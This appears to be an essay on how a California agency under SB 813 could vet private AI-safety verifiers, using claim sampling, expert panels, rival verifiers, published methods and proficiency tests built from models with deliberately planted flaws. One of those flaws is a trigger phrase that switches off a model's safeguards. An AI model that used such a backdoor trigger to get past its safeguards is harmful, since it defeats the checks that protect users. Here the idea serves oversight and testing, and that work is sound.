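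The agency should draw the 29 claims from all four audits. Suppose one careless team made all 24 of Oxbow's misstatements in a single audit. A random sample from the whole year would still have at least a 95 per cent chance of including a misstatement. If the agency instead took all 29 claims from one audit chosen at random, it would have only a one in four chance of choosing the audit with the misstatements.

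Some claims matter much more than others. A random sample of 29 claims has only a 12 per cent chance of including the one about biological misuse, so the agency should always check the few claims that a model's safety depends on and sample the rest.

A repeat test can give a different result even when the first was reported accurately, because models can give different answers to the same prompt. If Oxbow reported three successes in 1,000 attempts and the back-checker got seven, the gap could be due to chance. When two equally good tests produce ten successes between them, they split at least that unevenly about a third of the time. Working this out takes a statistician, whom California can hire without competing with AI companies for evaluation specialists.

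Even if all 60 claims in an audit proved accurate, Oxbow might still have left out an obvious attack.

### Panels and borrowed officials

The agency could hire outside experts for a few days at a time to find the missing attack. Five experts paid $3,000 a day for four days would cost $60,000 per verifier, or $300,000 a year for five verifiers. SB 813 already requires the agency to consult academics, AI companies, auditors and federal agencies as appropriate, though it doesn't set up a panel to judge applicants. European governments bring in foreign officials for joint assessments partly because a national authority may be too close to its own certifiers. California could choose experts from outside the state for the same reason.

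The agency would learn more from a panel of five experts by asking each one separately what attacks they would have tried that Oxbow didn't. The back-checker could then try those attacks and see whether they work. If the agency asked only whether Oxbow is competent, it might get polite opinions, some of them from experts who hope to work there.

Panels have the same main problem as accreditors' outside experts, who have often worked for the firms they assess. With only a few hundred specialists to choose from, the agency probably couldn't find five with no connection to Oxbow, its rivals or its clients. Disclosing these connections helps, and so does including academics who don't sell evaluations. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that seven commissioners couldn't cover every use of AI. That complaint applies less to a panel, because the agency can change the members for each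 kind of system.

Borrowing federal officials looks less promising than it did at the start of the year. CAISSI has a good technical reputation despite its size. Paul Christiano, who formerly led model alignment at OpenAI, was its head of AI safety in July. But in April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days. His replacement resigned after a few months. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, reported that the centre still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

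In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and influence. But a White House hostile to state AI laws could recall the staff California had borrowed, or discourage them from criticising a verifier whose client the administration favours.

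The British institute has more people to lend. In May it agreed to work with Australia's AI safety institute on best practice in evaluation and to share research, according to its own announcements. A state would be an unusual partner, but training California's staff might require little from the institute.

### Planted flaws and rival verifiers

Proficiency tests with planted flaws would suit an agency with few specialists. Outside specialists would take an openly available model and train weaknesses into it, such as a phrase that switches off its safeguards. They would use harmless stand-ins for dangerous knowledge. Oxbow would test the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and an official with no AI training could count how many of the planted flaws Oxbow found. The idea has some support in economic theory. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2012 paper by Rahman, who argued for contracts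 in which an employer deliberately changes something and checks whether the monitor reports it.

Suppose the agency plants ten flaws. A good verifier finds each one 90 per cent of the time and a poor one 50 per cent of the time. If the pass mark is eight, the good verifier passes about 93 per cent of the time and the poor one about 5 per cent of the time. The agency would learn far more from a single exercise than from years of waiting for incidents, because it creates the failures itself.

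Specialists would still have to build the flawed models, but the agency could pay them once and use the models to test several verifiers. It would then have to replace the models, because verifiers would discuss the flaws and former staff would remember them. More importantly, people can only plant flaws they have already thought of, so a verifier could find all ten and still miss a new kind of attack. Oxbow would also know it was being tested unless a real client agreed to help disguise the model.

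Rival verifiers could repeat part of each other's work instead. They have the right skills and a commercial reason to look hard. If a rival gets through safeguards that Oxbow approved, the successful attack is strong evidence. The agency then only has to ask whether a reasonable verifier would have tried that attack, which is a much narrower question for a panel than which firm is more expert.

With only two verifiers, though, each would know that the other would soon be checking its work, so both might do better by not reporting the other's failures. Gujarat avoided this by using engineering colleges that didn't sell the same audits. California could give the job to university laboratories, or pay a rival only for failures that a third party confirms. It would also need the developer to give another outside team access to its model, which the developer will probably resist on security grounds.

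### Publishing methods

Outsiders could do some of the agency's work for free if verifiers had to publish their methods. The annual summaries that SB 813 requires may not include enough detail for a researcher to notice what is missing. A full protocol would show which attacks the verifier tried, how long it spent on them and how it scored the answers.

In June 2026 UK AISI announced that it was making parts of its evaluation software open-source, as it had earlier done with its Inspect toolkit. If verifiers used common tools like these, a back-checker could rerun a test without rebuilding it. But an error in a shared tool would affect every verifier that used it, so some independent methods would still be useful.

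Verifiers can't publish everything. A list of biological attacks that worked on a model would help people trying to misuse it, and developers could train their models to refuse the exact questions on a published test. The agency could require verifiers to publish their general approach and scoring rules and to give it the questions in confidence. This only works if the agency can keep the questions secure, and a small office holding every verifier's attack records would be an obvious target for hackers.

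### Yes for some verifiers, no for others

The best argument that the agency could cope is that many of the worst failures by private checkers, such as those of BF Borgers, TÜV Rheinland and the auditors in Gujarat, were not subtle. A few accountants, investigators and statisticians could catch many such failures if they could open files and order back-checks. For harder questions, the agency could buy panels and planted tests for perhaps $1 million or $2 million a year, a tiny fraction of what the British institute spends. It could judge verifiers by whether other people's attacks on a model succeeded, so it would not have to discover new attacks itself.

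The best argument against relying on these checks is that they would leave the most dangerous kind of bad verifier in place. Once the agency had removed dishonest verifiers and those that kept sloppy records, the rest would differ mainly in how good their tests were. Developers would have reason to prefer the cheaper, weaker verifiers, and test quality is what the agency would be least able to judge. It might not know when to call a panel. UKAS's record on Grenfell, both before and after the fire, is discouraging.

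I think the argument against is stronger when the main evidence for a model's safety is that a verifier found nothing wrong. The planted tests and rival checks reduce the problem, but both depend on specialists choosing good attacks, and an agency with no specialists of its own can't tell whether the attacks are good.

Under SB 813's voluntary scheme, a weak verifier that the agency fails to spot does limited damage. If California made testing compulsory, as its agency recommended in November, a developer could use the weak verifier's report to show that it had met the state's requirement. The agency would then need a few specialists on its permanent staff before it licensed any verifiers, because someone has to choose the panel and decide what to do when its members disagree.
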